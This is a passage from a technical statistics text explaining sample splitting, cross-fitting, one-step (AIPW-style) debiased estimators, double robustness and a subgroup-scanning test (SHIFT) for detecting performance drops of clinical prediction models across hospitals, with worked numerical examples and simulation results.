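Flexible learners may not meet the condition because analysts let them become more complex as the data grow. A tree with a fixed number of leaves meets it, but a tree that gains leaves as the data grow may not. Even linear regression can violate the condition if the number of features increases with the sample size. Kennedy warns that the condition may rule out random forests and the lasso (a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero), and *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) considers it unlikely to hold for neural networks or boosted trees. The usual guarantee is therefore missing for these methods, though reusing the data will not necessarily cause serious bias.

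Where theory covers fitting both with and without sample splitting, splitting can allow much more complex models. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite results for a lasso regression in which s variables matter. The theory requires s² to be much smaller than the sample size without splitting, but only s to be much smaller with it. For 400 cases, this means roughly that s must be far below 20 without splitting and far below 400 with it.

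Limiting complexity would not have helped in the example with 20 subgroups. A fixed list of 20 is a very simple class, but the argument also depends on the fitted function converging as the data grow. When no subgroup is truly worse, the choice of the worst one never converges, and its apparent excess stays at nearly two standard errors however large the subgroups become.

*Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators* (Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern, 2022) proves that splitting is unnecessary if removing any single case barely changes the fitted function. An average of many models, each fitted to a random subsample drawn without replacement, can meet this condition. If each subsample is a small part of the data, only a small share of the models use any given case. A standard random forest offers less protection, because each tree's training sample includes about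 63% of the cases. Reusing the data is attractive when the sample is small, but the analyst has to know that the learner is stable enough.

### How much damage reuse does in simulations

Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which very little information leaks from each case into its own prediction. They estimated the effect of a treatment on an outcome Y, with a nuisance function g for the influence of other features. For each case in the fitting data, the fitted value was the truth plus a small part of the case's own deviation from it:

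ĝ(Xi) = g(Xi) + (Yi − g(Xi)) / N^(1/2 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, for example, the leaked part is 2.5% of the deviation for 10,000 cases and 0.4% for a million. Between those sample sizes, the leak shrinks by a factor of 6 and sampling noise by a factor of 10, so the bias grows relative to the noise, even though the fit would be excellent by machine learning standards. In the simulation, the estimates from reused data were clearly too low. When the researchers fitted the function on one half of the data and evaluated it on the other, then swapped the halves, the bias disappeared and the spread of the estimates stayed about the same.

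Ahrens and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary learners. Each of their 1,000 simulated datasets had 1,000 cases and 200 instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only through the treatment. The nuisance function predicted the treatment from the instruments, only six of which were useful. The true effect was zero. When boosted trees were fitted and used on the same cases, the average estimate was 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. With held-out predictions, the average was −0.02, and 95.9% of the intervals contained the true value. Without splitting, linear regression on all 200 instruments also produced no intervals that contained it, so the problem is not confined to machine learning.

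Reuse sometimes does less harm. In another simulation by Ahrens and colleagues, with 9,915 cases and random forests of limited depth, coverage was 91.1% without splitting and 94.5% with it. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, used data on 1,566 people to estimate how much weight people gain after giving up smoking. Six estimates, some with splitting and some without, all fell between 3.32 and 3.39 kg. However, this agreement does not show that the confidence intervals are reliable. Checking that requires simulated data with a known answer.

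### Karim and Fu's comparison

Karim and Fu (2026) made such a check in *When Sample-Splitting Choices Matter in TMLE and AIPW* by varying which cases the analyst used for fitting. They simulated 2,500 datasets of 3,000 cases each, in which a statin-like treatment had a true effect of −0.108 on a binary outcome. The estimates depended on an outcome model and a propensity model, which gives the probability of treatment for a case with given features. The propensity model closely resembles the classifier behind π, since both predict which of two groups a case belongs to.

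AIPW and TMLE, the two methods in the title, both correct for average fitting error. AIPW adds a correction to the plug-in estimate, while TMLE adjusts the outcome model before plugging it in. Karim and Fu compared eight versions, once with simple models (mainly logistic regression and a smooth additive model) and once with a single random forest. In each comparison, all eight versions used the same learners and the same limits on extreme propensities. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true effect.

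| Method | Held out from the test cases | Coverage, simple models | Coverage, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW | Neither model | 0.932 | 0.483 |
| TMLE | Neither model | 0.928 | 0.384 |
| TMLE | Outcome model only | 0.929 | 0.124 |
| TMLE, one split into halves | Both models | 0.918 | 0.999 |
| TMLE, five rotating parts | Both models | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| AIPW, five rotating parts | Both models | 0.936 | 0.938 |
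| TMLE, three rotating parts | Both models | 0.935 | 0.993 |
| AIPW, three rotating parts | Both models | 0.939 | 0.911 |

With simple models, splitting made almost no difference. Apart from the single split into halves, all the methods had coverage between 0.928 and 0.939, and every pair was equivalent within Karim and Fu's preset margin of two percentage points.

When Karim and Fu used the random forest and fitted the propensity model on the test cases, coverage was between 0.12 and 0.48, so a 5% test would have wrongly rejected the true effect between 52% and 88% of the time. The reported standard errors were less than half the correct size. When they fitted both models on data separate from the test cases, coverage rose to between 0.91 and 1.00.

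Holding out only the outcome model gave the worst result of all. Its coverage was 0.124, compared with 0.999 for TMLE with five rotating parts, which fitted the outcome model in the same way but also held out the propensity model. This suggests that a test of performance differences may still have a serious problem if the analyst holds out Z0 but fits π on the test cases. Software defaults can lead to this mistake. According to Karim and Fu, a recent version of the R package tmle holds out the outcome model but not the propensity model by default.

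Splitting did not make the intervals accurate, though. Coverage of 0.999 means they were much too wide, and the single split into halves overstated its standard error by 128%. A test based on them would lose power. AIPW with five parts had nearly the right coverage but an average error of −0.029, which is large compared with the true effect of −0.108.

A second simulated design, in which the outcome depended less smoothly on the features, gave similar results. Coverage was 0.02 to 0.41 when the propensity forest was fitted on data that included the test cases, and about 0.95 when both models were fitted without them. Karim and Fu also analysed records of 5,735 critically ill adults, some of whom had received a heart catheter. When they added a random forest to the simple models, the standard errors without splitting fell from about 0.013 to 0.005. When both models were fitted without the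 test cases, the standard errors fell only to about 0.012. The true effect is unknown, but such a large gain in apparent precision from adding one learner is suspicious.

Other flexible learners may not fail so badly, since Karim and Fu deliberately used a forest on its own to make overfitting severe. They also did not establish why fitting the propensity model on the test cases did so much damage. Splitting does not help with poor overlap. In simulations with simple models and many propensities near 0 or 1, TMLE's coverage was 0.786 when the propensity model was fitted on the test cases and 0.789 when it was fitted on separate cases.

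### What still leaks across a split

The held-out argument requires that the test cases have no influence on the fitted functions. An analyst can break this requirement without training a model on the test cases.

One way is to choose features before splitting. Singh and colleagues drop features that are uncorrelated with the loss before testing for covariate shift, and they choose which to drop using only the training half. In the example of the 20 identical subgroups, suppose the analyst finds the worst one using all 500 cases and then tests it on a random half of its cases. The expected excess is still 16 points, because the test cases helped to make the subgroup look bad and setting them aside afterwards does not undo that.

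The same applies to tuning. An analyst who tries several forests and keeps the one with the most convincing test result has used the test cases to choose the forest. Choosing the limits for extreme density ratios can leak information from the test cases in the same way, as can choosing the tolerance, which Singh and colleagues want a domain expert to set in advance. Cross-validation inside the training half is safe, but Karim and Fu warn that cross-validation within a learner does not replace a separate test set. If the learner receives all the data, its final fit uses every test case, even if it chose its settings by cross-validation.

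Repeated records are harder to notice. A patient with three admissions has three rows in a readmission dataset, and a random split may put two in the training half and one in the test half. A flexible model can then identify the patient from an unusual combination of age and diagnoses. As an extreme case, suppose every source record appears twice and the outcome model memorises its training data. About half of the held-out records then have a copy in the training half and a residual of zero, so the correction of −0.03 in the earlier example shrinks to about −0.015 despite the split.

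The usual remedy is to split by patient, so that all of a person's records fall on the same side. Ahrens and colleagues recommend the equivalent for data that follow the same people over time. If some patients attended both hospitals, the analyst should assign each of them to the same side in both datasets. By the same reasoning, cases related through a shared ward or doctor should probably stay together.

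Balkus and colleagues prove that a random split that ignores correlation still makes the reuse term negligible in large samples, as long as the correlation is limited and the fitting error shrinks fast enough. The proof does not cover cases that may be perfectly correlated, such as duplicate records. Correlation also biases cross-validated estimates of prediction error, which analysts use for tuning. The standard error of the test has to allow for correlation however the analyst splits the data.

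Leakage can also occur before the analyst receives the data. If the developers trained the model under evaluation on some of the source cases, its source losses will be too low. Suppose they are 4 percentage points too low for both routine and complex cases. The fitted Z0 is then 0.06 for routine cases and 0.26 for complex ones, and the outcome shift term is 0.09 instead of 0.05. Splitting the source data does not help, because the losses are too low in both halves, so the analyst needs source cases that the developers did not use for training.

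## The bias that splitting leaves, and its correction

Splitting makes the errors in the fitted functions independent of the test cases, but it does not make them smaller. Suppose the outcome model is correct for routine cases but predicts an expected source loss of 0.26 for complex cases, when the true value is 0.30. The plug-in estimate of E1[Z0] is the average of these fitted losses over the target cases, which is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.18 instead of 0.20. Fresh target cases give the same estimate, because half of them are complex too.

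Outcome shift now appears to be 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07 instead of 0.05. If the tolerance is 0.05, the null hypothesis is only just true, and a test at the 5% level should reject it 5% of the time. With 200 target cases in the test, it rejects about 17% of the time. With 2,000 cases and the same outcome model, it rejects about 70% of the time, because the test is more precise but the error is still 0.02.

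Errors like this are common in flexible regression. These methods reduce noise by pulling each case's prediction towards those for other cases, so they tend to underestimate high expected losses and overestimate low ones. Ahrens and colleagues call the effect on the final estimate regularisation bias, to distinguish it from the overfitting bias that splitting removes. Regularisation bias shrinks as the source data grow, but usually more slowly than sampling noise does. Feng and colleagues argue that, for this reason, plug-in estimates generally cannot support confidence intervals.

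### Adding the source residuals

The analyst can measure the mistake using the held-out source cases. Complex source cases have an average loss of 0.30 and a prediction of 0.26, so their residuals, ℓ − Ẑ0, average 0.04. Complex cases are only 20% of the source, but weighting them by π = 2.5 gives them the 50% share they have in the target. The weighted residuals then average 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, which is exactly the amount missing from the plug-in estimate. The one-step estimate adds the two together:

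one-step estimate of E1[Z0] = Ê1[Ẑ0] + Ê0[π̂(ℓ − Ẑ0)]

Here Ê1 and Ê0 are averages over the held-out target and source cases. The outcome shift term is the average target loss minus this estimate, and the covariate shift term is this estimate minus the average source loss. Feng and colleagues use such estimates to explain performance gaps. They point out that the method is AIPW with the dataset as the treatment. Karim and Fu's comparison also included AIPW.

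### The error that remains

Because of the split, the analyst can treat π̂ and Ẑ0 as fixed functions. Leaving sampling noise aside, the error of the one-step estimate is

E1[Ẑ0] + E0[π̂(ℓ − Ẑ0)] − E1[Z0]

Two facts simplify this expression. Source cases with features x have an average loss of Z0(x), and π̂ and Ẑ0 depend only on x, so Z0 can replace ℓ in the middle term. Also, by the definition of π, the target average of any function of the features equals its source average weighted by π. Hence E1[Ẑ0] − E1[Z0] = −E0[π(Z0 − Ẑ0)], and the error becomes

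E0[π̂(Z0 − Ẑ0)] − E0[π(Z0 − Ẑ0)] = E0[(π̂ − π)(Z0 − Ẑ0)]

For each kind of case, the error in the density ratio multiplies the error in the outcome model. If the fitted ratio for complex cases is 2.25 instead of 2.5, the remaining error is 0.2 × (−0.25) × 0.04 = −0.002, a tenth of the plug-in error. The ratio for routine cases has no effect because the outcome model is correct for them.

The table compares the one-step estimate with the plug-in estimate and with simple reweighting of the source losses, which needs no outcome model. The true value is 0.200.

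| Fitted Z0, complex cases | Fitted π, complex cases | Plug-in | Reweighted | One-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (correct) | 2.5 (correct) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.26 | 2.5 (correct) | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.30 (correct) | 2.25 | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.200 |
| 0.26 | 2.25 | 0.180 | 0.185 | 0.198 |

The one-step estimate is correct if either function is correct, a property called double robustness. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) prove this for the same formula in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, where they use the formula to explain why an outcome's average differs between two samples.

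Double robustness does not protect the estimate when both fitted functions are badly wrong. In this example, the correction increases the error if the fitted ratio for complex cases is more than twice the true one. An analyst who balances the two datasets before training the classifier, and then mistakenly multiplies its odds by 25, gets a ratio of 62.5. The correction is then 0.5, and the estimate of E1[Z0] is 0.68. Omitting the factor of 25 when it is needed does much less damage. The ratio is then 0.1 and the correction is 0.0008, which leaves roughly the plug-in estimate.

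Clipping also weakens the correction for cases that are rare in the source, where the outcome model is most likely to be wrong. For example, the transplant patients from earlier made up 5% of the target and 0.02% of the source. If Ẑ0 is 0.3 too low for them, the plug-in error is −0.015. With the true ratio of 250, the correction would remove all of this error on average, but with a cap of 100 it removes only 0.006.

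### Influence functions

The correction term comes from the influence function of E1[Z0], which describes how much E1[Z0] would change if the data contained one more case of a given kind. An additional source case would change it by π(x)(ℓ − Z0(x))/n0, and an additional target case would change it by (Z0(x) − E1[Z0])/n1.

We can check this in the example by comparing the formula with a direct calculation. For a complex source case that the model gets wrong, the formula gives 2.5 × (1 − 0.30)/10,000 = 0.000175. Adding one more such case would raise the source error rate on complex cases from 600/2,000 to 601/2,001, an increase of 0.00035. Complex cases are half of the target, so E1[Z0] would rise by half of that, also 0.000175.

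The influence function averages zero over the population when it uses the true functions, but generally not when it uses fitted ones. Its average then estimates how far the plug-in estimate is from the truth, and the one-step estimate adds this average to the plug-in estimate. Only the source part appears in the formula, because the plug-in estimate is already the average of Ẑ0 over the target test cases, so the target part cancels. The estimate is called "one-step" because the correction resembles a step of Newton's method for solving equations, which makes a linear correction to the current guess.

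Some quantities have no influence function. Singh and colleagues faced this problem in a test of whether outcome shift in a few variables explains a fall in performance. The test compares patients with exactly the same predicted risk in the source, and a tiny change in the risk model can change which patients those are. They solved the problem by grouping the risks into 40 bins, so that small changes in the model move few patients to a different bin.

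### Neyman orthogonality

The derivation also shows that the one-step error shrinks faster than the plug-in error when the errors in both functions shrink together. If both function errors shrink to a fraction λ of their size in the last row of the table, the plug-in error is −0.02λ and the one-step error is −0.002λ². Halving both function errors therefore halves the plug-in error, from −0.02 to −0.01, but quarters the one-step error, from −0.002 to −0.0005.

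At λ = 0, the derivative of the plug-in error is −0.02 and that of the one-step error is zero. A score is Neyman orthogonal if its average has a zero derivative for errors in every direction. The term is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced such scores in 1959 for testing hypotheses in parametric models. According to Ahrens and colleagues, an analyst who uses such a score can compute standard errors as if the nuisance functions were known, provided the data are split and the fitted functions are accurate enough.

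### How accurate the fitted functions must be

The remaining error must be negligible compared with sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remaining error is at most the product of the root mean squared errors of π̂ and Ẑ0. In the example, these errors are 0.112 and 0.0179, so the bound is 0.002. The usual product-of-errors condition is that this product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2).

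The remaining error becomes negligible relative to sampling noise if each function's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). If the sample grows 16-fold, sampling noise falls to a quarter. Errors that shrink exactly as n^(−1/4) fall to a half, so their product also falls to a quarter and shrinks only as fast as the noise. Errors that shrink as n^(−1/3) fall to about 0.4 and their product to about 0.16, so the product shrinks faster than the noise. The two rates need not be equal. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues note that the weights can converge very slowly if the regression converges quickly, and vice versa.

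This is much less demanding than the plug-in estimate's requirement that the average error of Ẑ0 itself shrink faster than n^(−1/2). Even the error of a correctly specified logistic regression shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/2).

Double robustness is also less useful for testing than it appears from the table. If Ẑ0 never approaches Z0, perhaps because the analyst left out an important interaction, the product shrinks only as fast as the error in π̂. The estimate still converges to the truth, but usually too slowly for a valid test. Singh and colleagues and Feng and colleagues therefore assume that both functions converge to the truth, in addition to the condition on the product.

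Analysts can't easily tell whether a given learner is accurate enough. If they know only that a function of d features has s bounded derivatives, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−s/(2s + d)). That rate is better than n^(−1/4) only if s is more than half of d. With 27 features, the function needs at least 14 bounded derivatives, as many as the Donsker condition requires without splitting. Splitting helps more when the function is simple in some other way, such as depending on only a few features.

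Ahrens and colleagues list results of this kind for the lasso, neural networks and random forests, but each depends on strong assumptions or special tuning. Many of these guarantees do not cover standard software with default settings, and for some tree-based methods the error at a given point may not shrink as the sample grows. The n^(−1/4) condition is therefore mostly an assumption about the problem that the analyst cannot confirm from the data.

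### A large source and a small target

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues state the condition in terms of the combined sample size, n0 + n1, with the target's share fixed. With 10,000 source cases and 400 target cases, considering n0 and n1 separately is more informative. The error in Ẑ0 shrinks as n0 grows. The error in π̂ depends mainly on the smaller dataset, so it shrinks as n1 grows, as does most of the sampling noise.

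Suppose both errors shrink at the borderline rate, in proportion to n0^(−1/4) and n1^(−1/4). Dividing their product by the sampling noise, n1^(−1/2), gives (n1/n0)^(1/4). If the two samples are equal in size, this ratio is 1 however large they are, so the remaining error never becomes negligible. With a source 25 times as large as the target, the ratio is 0.45, and with a million source cases and 400 target cases it is 0.14. These figures ignore constants, but they show that a large source can partly make up for a crude density ratio.

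Collecting only more target cases has the opposite effect on this ratio. The estimate becomes more accurate, but its noise falls faster than its remaining error, as it did in Hu and Lei's simulations. The analyst therefore needs a better outcome model to keep the test valid.

With only two kinds of case, the remaining error is tiny. If the analyst fits both functions by simple averages on half of each dataset, the typical errors for complex cases are about 0.0145 in Z0 and 0.19 in π. The product of these errors and the 20% share of complex cases is about 0.0006, a fiftieth of the sampling noise in the test. With 27 features and 200 target cases for fitting, however, the classifier might barely distinguish the datasets and give a ratio close to 1 everywhere. The correction would then recover only 0.008 of the missing 0.02, leaving an error of 0.012. To reduce this to 0.003, the analyst would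 have to improve the estimate of the loss for complex cases from 0.26 to 0.29. The source data are enough for this, whereas improving π takes more target cases, though these can be unlabelled.

### Plug-in and one-step tests in simulations

Singh and colleagues compared the plug-in and one-step tests on simulated data with covariate shift but no outcome shift. Two of the four features had lower averages in the target than in the source, and one of those also varied less, but the outcome depended on the features in the same way. The model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.5%. The plug-in test falsely detected outcome shift, while the one-step test kept its Type I error under control. Both tests were evaluated on held-out data, so splitting alone was not enough to prevent the false alarms.

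These tests look for a harmed subgroup as well as an overall fall in performance, and the subgroup search probably makes the plug-in error worse. The detector marks cases where the target loss seems to exceed Ẑ0, so it tends to select cases for which Ẑ0 is too low. Errors in opposite directions can cancel over the whole target dataset, but they are less likely to cancel in a subgroup chosen this way.

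A different set of tests checks whether a shift in particular variables is enough to explain the fall. Rejecting the null rules out those variables as a sufficient explanation. The corrected, one-step tests had less power to rule out wrong explanations, so they would leave the analyst with more candidates than necessary. Singh and colleagues consider this acceptable if the aim is to avoid missing a possible repair. Some loss of power is to be expected, because the weighted residuals add noise. However, the comparison makes the plug-in tests look better than they are, since a test that rejects too many true nulls will often reject more false ones as well. For the outcome shift term in the running example, the extra noise raises the standard error only from 0.029 to 0.030 with 5,000 held-out source cases.

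Feng and colleagues found a similar difference in confidence intervals for the terms of a performance gap. As the samples grew, the coverage of 90% intervals approached 90% with the correction but not with plug-in estimates.

The 9,915-case simulation by Ahrens and colleagues also separates the effect of the correction from that of splitting. It examines how eligibility for a US retirement savings plan affects household assets, with a true average effect of about $6,889. Regression adjustment, a plug-in method, averages differences between predicted outcomes. Inverse propensity weighting reweights the observed outcomes, and AIPW is the one-step method. The table gives each method's average error over 10,000 simulated datasets, with and without cross-fitting (the parts of the data taking turns as the test set).

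| Method | Error without cross-fitting | Error with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Regression adjustment | $644 | $595 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | $747 | $756 |
| AIPW | $142 | $47 |

Cross-fitting barely helped the two methods without an orthogonal score. Their 95% intervals still contained the true effect only 83% and 85% of the time, even though Ahrens and colleagues built them from the actual spread of the estimates, which a real analyst would not know. The low coverage therefore came from bias rather than a poor standard error. The correction made more difference than cross-fitting in this simulation, but using both gave the smallest error. In their simulation with 200 instruments, however, the methods without cross-fitting failed despite having orthogonal scores.

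Quintas-Martinez and colleagues tested double robustness by deliberately omitting squared terms that belonged in the models. When they omitted the terms from only the regression or only the classifier, the combined estimate was about as accurate as the method that relied only on the correct model. When they omitted them from both, its errors were much larger than when both models were correct. With neural networks and boosted trees, which they did not deliberately misspecify, the combined estimate was generally at least as accurate as the better of regression and reweighting.

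### Undersmoothing instead of a correction

Cai and colleagues rely on undersmoothing the classifier in DISDE and use no correction term. Without undersmoothing or a correction term, errors in the density ratio directly affect a reweighted estimate. For E1[Z0], the resulting error is E0[(π̂ − π)Z0], which is −0.015 in the earlier table.

To see how undersmoothing helps, suppose the complex cases consist of many small diagnostic groups, all with a true density ratio of 2.5. A heavily smoothed classifier gives 2.25 for every group. An undersmoothed one is noisier and gives 2.0 for a random half of the groups and 3.0 for the rest. It predicts worse, with an error of 0.5 in each group instead of 0.25. But its errors cancel when the analyst averages over the groups, and the reweighted estimate is 0.20 again. The errors cancel only if they are unrelated to the losses.

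The theory behind DISDE uses kernel smoothing, which makes the prediction for each case by averaging over nearby cases. The bandwidth, σ, sets how near those cases must be. The bias of the fitted classifier is proportional to σ^k, where k depends on the type of kernel and the smoothness of the true function. Cai and colleagues require nσ^(2k) to approach zero, so the bias must shrink faster than n^(−1/2).

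With a single feature, k = 4 and 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants, the best bandwidth for prediction is n^(−1/9), or 0.36, which gives a bias of 0.017. This bias is larger than n^(−1/2), which is 0.01. Reducing the bandwidth to 0.25 lowers the bias to 0.004 but makes individual predictions noisier.

Under these conditions, the final estimate has errors of order n^(−1/2) even if the classifier converges as slowly as n^(−1/4). Cai and colleagues' calculations also suggest that no other estimator of the same quantity has a lower variance in large samples. An analyst who undersmooths successfully can therefore leave out the correction without losing accuracy in large samples.

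In practice, analysts must judge how much to undersmooth, and the kernel theory does not directly apply to the random forests used in Cai and colleagues' census experiments. A one-step estimate requires fitting a second function, but the analyst can choose both models by ordinary cross-validation. The one-step estimate seems safer for testing whether outcome shift exceeds a tolerance.

### Corrections for several steps

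A hospital may also want to know which features account for the covariate shift term. For example, its patients may be older, or they may have different diagnoses at the same age. To separate these explanations, the analyst can estimate the loss for a hypothetical population with the source's ages, the target's diagnoses at each age and the source's outcomes.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues estimate such quantities with a chain of regressions. Here the analyst would regress the loss on age and diagnosis in the source, regress the resulting predictions on age in the target, and average the final predictions over the source's ages. Each regression has its own correction, made of weighted residuals. The estimate is correct if, at each step, either the regression or the weights are correct, a property they call multiple robustness. The analyst must know a causal order for the features, such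 as age before diagnosis. With K features, the method can need K regressions and K sets of weights, so a small target sample soon limits its use.

They also describe a way to estimate π without a classifier, by choosing the function m that minimises

E0[m(X)²] − 2E1[m(X)]

With two kinds of case, this is 0.8a² + 0.2b² − 2(0.5a + 0.5b), where a and b are the values of m for routine and complex cases. The minimum is at a = 0.625 and b = 2.5, which are the true density ratios. Each expectation is an average within one dataset, so the formula needs no sample-size factor.

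Similar criteria exist for the weights in many other problems, and statisticians call the approach automatic debiasing. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) extends it to comparisons of language models. People choose the better of two models' answers to a prompt, and the analyst fits a score for each model that depends on the prompt. The aim is to estimate the average difference between two models' scores in a domain such as medical questions. The correction adds weighted residuals, where a residual is the difference between a person's choice and the probability implied by the fitted scores. Since people may never have compared the two models directly, the residuals also come from comparisons with other models. If the prompts in the intended domain differ from those in the data, a density ratio adjusts for the difference, much as π does for a hospital's mix of patients.

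## Testing for a harmed subgroup found by the data

The one-step estimate above averages over the whole target, and an average can hide serious harm to a few patients. Singh and colleagues give the example of a readmission model with an accuracy of 85% at one hospital and 83% at another. That could be a fall of 2 points for everyone, or a fall of 20 points for a tenth of the patients and none for the rest. In their method, SHIFT (Subgroup-scanning Hierarchical Inference Framework for performance drifT), the analyst first tests whether performance has fallen too far in any sizeable subgroup and, if it has, then tests which variables could account for the fall. SHIFT relies on sample splitting more heavily than a test of the average does, because it uses the data to find the subgroup.

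### The two null hypotheses

A subgroup A can be any set of feature values, provided that it makes up more than a minimum share, ε, of both the source and the target. The first stage has one null hypothesis for each kind of shift:

Outcome shift: E1[Z1 − Z0 | X in A] ≤ τ for every such A

Covariate shift: E1[Z0 | X in A] − E0[Z0 | X in A] ≤ τ for every such A

In the running example with τ = 0.05, outcome shift adds exactly 0.05 to the average loss, so a null hypothesis about the average is true. But the error rate on complex cases rises by 0.10, so the null hypothesis about subgroups is false.

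Covariate shift can worsen performance in a subgroup only if the subgroup contains both easier and harder cases. In the example, Z0 is 0.30 for all complex cases, so a change in the mix of those cases cannot change their average. The whole dataset contains both easier and harder cases, and its average rises by 0.06.

This definition can also produce a harmed subgroup when no prediction has become less reliable. Suppose the source and target have the same error rates and the same share of complex cases (20%), but the share of patients discharged at weekends rises from 30% to 60%. Weekend discharge is unrelated to complexity or errors. A subgroup made up of complex patients discharged at weekends and routine patients discharged on weekdays would be 10% complex in the source and 27% complex in the target, so its expected loss would rise from 0.119 to 0.155. To avoid this problem, a form of collider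 bias, Singh and colleagues drop features that are uncorrelated with the loss before testing for covariate shift. A feature weakly related to the loss would pass this filter and could still have a similar effect.

The analyst must choose ε as well as τ in advance. Singh and colleagues used ε = 0.05 in their experiments and suggest that in medicine even a one- or two-point change in accuracy may matter.

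### Learning the subgroup

There are infinitely many possible subgroups, but for outcome shift the analyst doesn't need to search through them. Let h(x) be 1 for cases in the subgroup and 0 for the rest. Apart from the size limit, the null hypothesis is equivalent to

the largest value of E1[(Z1 − Z0 − τ)h] over all h ≤ 0

Each marked case adds the amount by which its expected loss has risen beyond the tolerance. The best choice is therefore to mark every case for which that amount is positive, which gives the detector

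h(x) = 1 if Ẑ1(x) − Ẑ0(x) > τ

In the example, the amount is 0.05 for complex cases and −0.05 for routine ones. Marking only the complex cases gives 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, while marking everyone gives zero.

The analyst fits Ẑ1, Ẑ0 and the detector on one part of the data. If that part is half of each dataset, it includes 100 complex target cases, and the estimated rise for complex cases has a standard error of 0.051. The detector will then miss the complex cases about 16% of the time.

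For covariate shift, the best subgroup is harder to find because adding a case changes the subgroup's average in both datasets. Singh and colleagues show that the best detector marks cases for which

(Ẑ0(x) − λ)(ωπ̂(x) − 1) ≥ 0

Here ω is the subgroup's share of the source divided by its share of the target. The rule marks cases harder than λ that have become relatively more common in the subgroup, and cases easier than λ that have become relatively rarer. The analyst tries a grid of values for λ and ω and keeps the best detector.

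### Testing it on the other part

On the held-out data, the analyst computes the one-step estimate for the marked cases only. For outcome shift, the estimated excess over the tolerance is

Ê1[(ℓ − Ẑ0)h] / Ê1[h] − Ê0[π̂(ℓ − Ẑ0)h] / Ê1[h] − τ

If the detector marks the complex cases, the held-out half of the target data contains 100 of them, with an average loss of 0.40, and the held-out half of the source data contains 1,000, with an average loss of 0.30. The estimated excess is 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.05, with a standard error of 0.051.

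The analyst uses a multiplier bootstrap to compute a p-value for this estimate, the probability of an excess at least this large if the true excess were zero. The analyst subtracts the mean from the cases' contributions, multiplies each result by a random number from a standard normal distribution, and averages the products. Repeating this many times shows how much the estimate varies by chance. The p-value is the share of these simulated averages that exceed the observed estimate. Here it is about 0.16, so the analyst cannot reject the null hypothesis. With τ = 0, the excess would be 0.10 and the p-value about 0.025.

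The bootstrap is fast because it doesn't refit any models. For a single subgroup, it gives nearly the same answer as comparing the estimate with its standard error. It is more useful with several detectors, because the analyst can apply the same random numbers to all of them and simulate their largest estimate.

### Why one learned subgroup is enough

The null hypothesis covers every subgroup larger than the minimum size ε, so if it is true, it holds for any such subgroup the detector marks. The detector is built from the fitting data, so it is fixed before the analyst turns to the held-out cases. A 5% test of the marked subgroup on those cases therefore raises a false alarm at most about 5% of the time, even if the detector is poor. This requires the marked subgroup to be larger than ε, because the null hypothesis allows any fall in performance in smaller ones. It also requires the fitted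 functions to be accurate enough for the one-step estimate to work.

The test is conservative in two ways. First, if outcomes have not shifted, the marked subgroup's true change is zero, which is below a tolerance of 0.05. With 100 marked target cases and an error rate of 20%, the test would then reject about 0.2% of the time instead of 5%. Second, the test has less power when a subgroup is worse off. If the detector in the example marks everyone, the true change among marked cases is exactly 0.05, so the test has only a 5% chance of rejecting, even though the true change among complex cases is twice the tolerance.

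Another approach is to test many subgroups together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, examined COMPAS, a model that predicts reoffending, using data on 6,781 people. They tested 58 groups defined by race, sex and age, and flagged those whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. Their method limits the expected share of flags that are false, here to 10%. It can identify several harmed groups, whereas SHIFT's single test shows only that at least one exists. But they compared groups within one dataset, so they did not need to estimate how the same people would have fared elsewhere.

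A rejection in SHIFT applies to the marked cases on average, so some of them may be no worse off. Singh and colleagues describe the subgroup by fitting short if-then rules that approximate the detector. The p-value applies only to the detector, so a hospital that plans to act on the simpler rule should check that rule separately.

### Which variables explain the fall

The second stage tests candidate explanations, each of which involves only a few variables, xs. For outcome shift, the candidate is a new outcome model for the target that uses only those variables and the risk the patient would have had in the source, μ0(x):

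ps(y | x) = p1(y | xs, μ0(x))

If Zs is the expected loss under this model, the null hypothesis is that the candidate leaves no more than τ unexplained:

E1[Z1 − Zs | X in A] ≤ τ for every subgroup A above the minimum size

Suppose half of the complex patients have kidney disease. In the source, 30% of complex patients return to hospital whether or not they have it, and the model always predicts that they will not return. In the target, 50% of those with kidney disease and 30% of the others return, so the average is 40%, as before. A candidate based on kidney disease reproduces both rates and leaves nothing unexplained. A candidate based on sex, which is unrelated to kidney disease here, gives every complex patient a risk of 40%. It leaves 0.10 unexplained for patients with kidney disease, so with τ = 0.05 its null hypothesis is false.

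For covariate shift, the chosen variables follow their target distribution, and the others keep their source distribution given the chosen ones. A candidate based on age, for example, combines the target's ages with the source's diagnoses at each age. Some earlier methods assume that such shifts occurred and measure their effects, but Singh and colleagues test whether each one fits. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the analyst tests only a chosen list of subsets.

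The outcome candidate has no influence function unless the analyst rounds the source risks into bins. SHIFT uses 40 bins, so all risks between 0.2875 and 0.3125 become 0.30. Feng and colleagues, who introduced this rounding, used 20 bins.

Rounding introduces error. If the target risk rises one for one with the source risk, the target risk at the edge of a bin differs from that at its centre by 0.0125. This matters little with a tolerance of 0.05 but more with 0.02. The proof also assumes that no patient's true risk lies within some small distance of a bin edge, which is implausible when risk varies continuously. Feng and colleagues assumed only that no risk falls exactly on an edge, but they then also had to assume that the fitted bins become accurate very quickly as the data grow. The tests in the two stages together use seven kinds of nuisance function, including a density ratio that describes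 how the remaining variables depend on the chosen ones.

### Simulations

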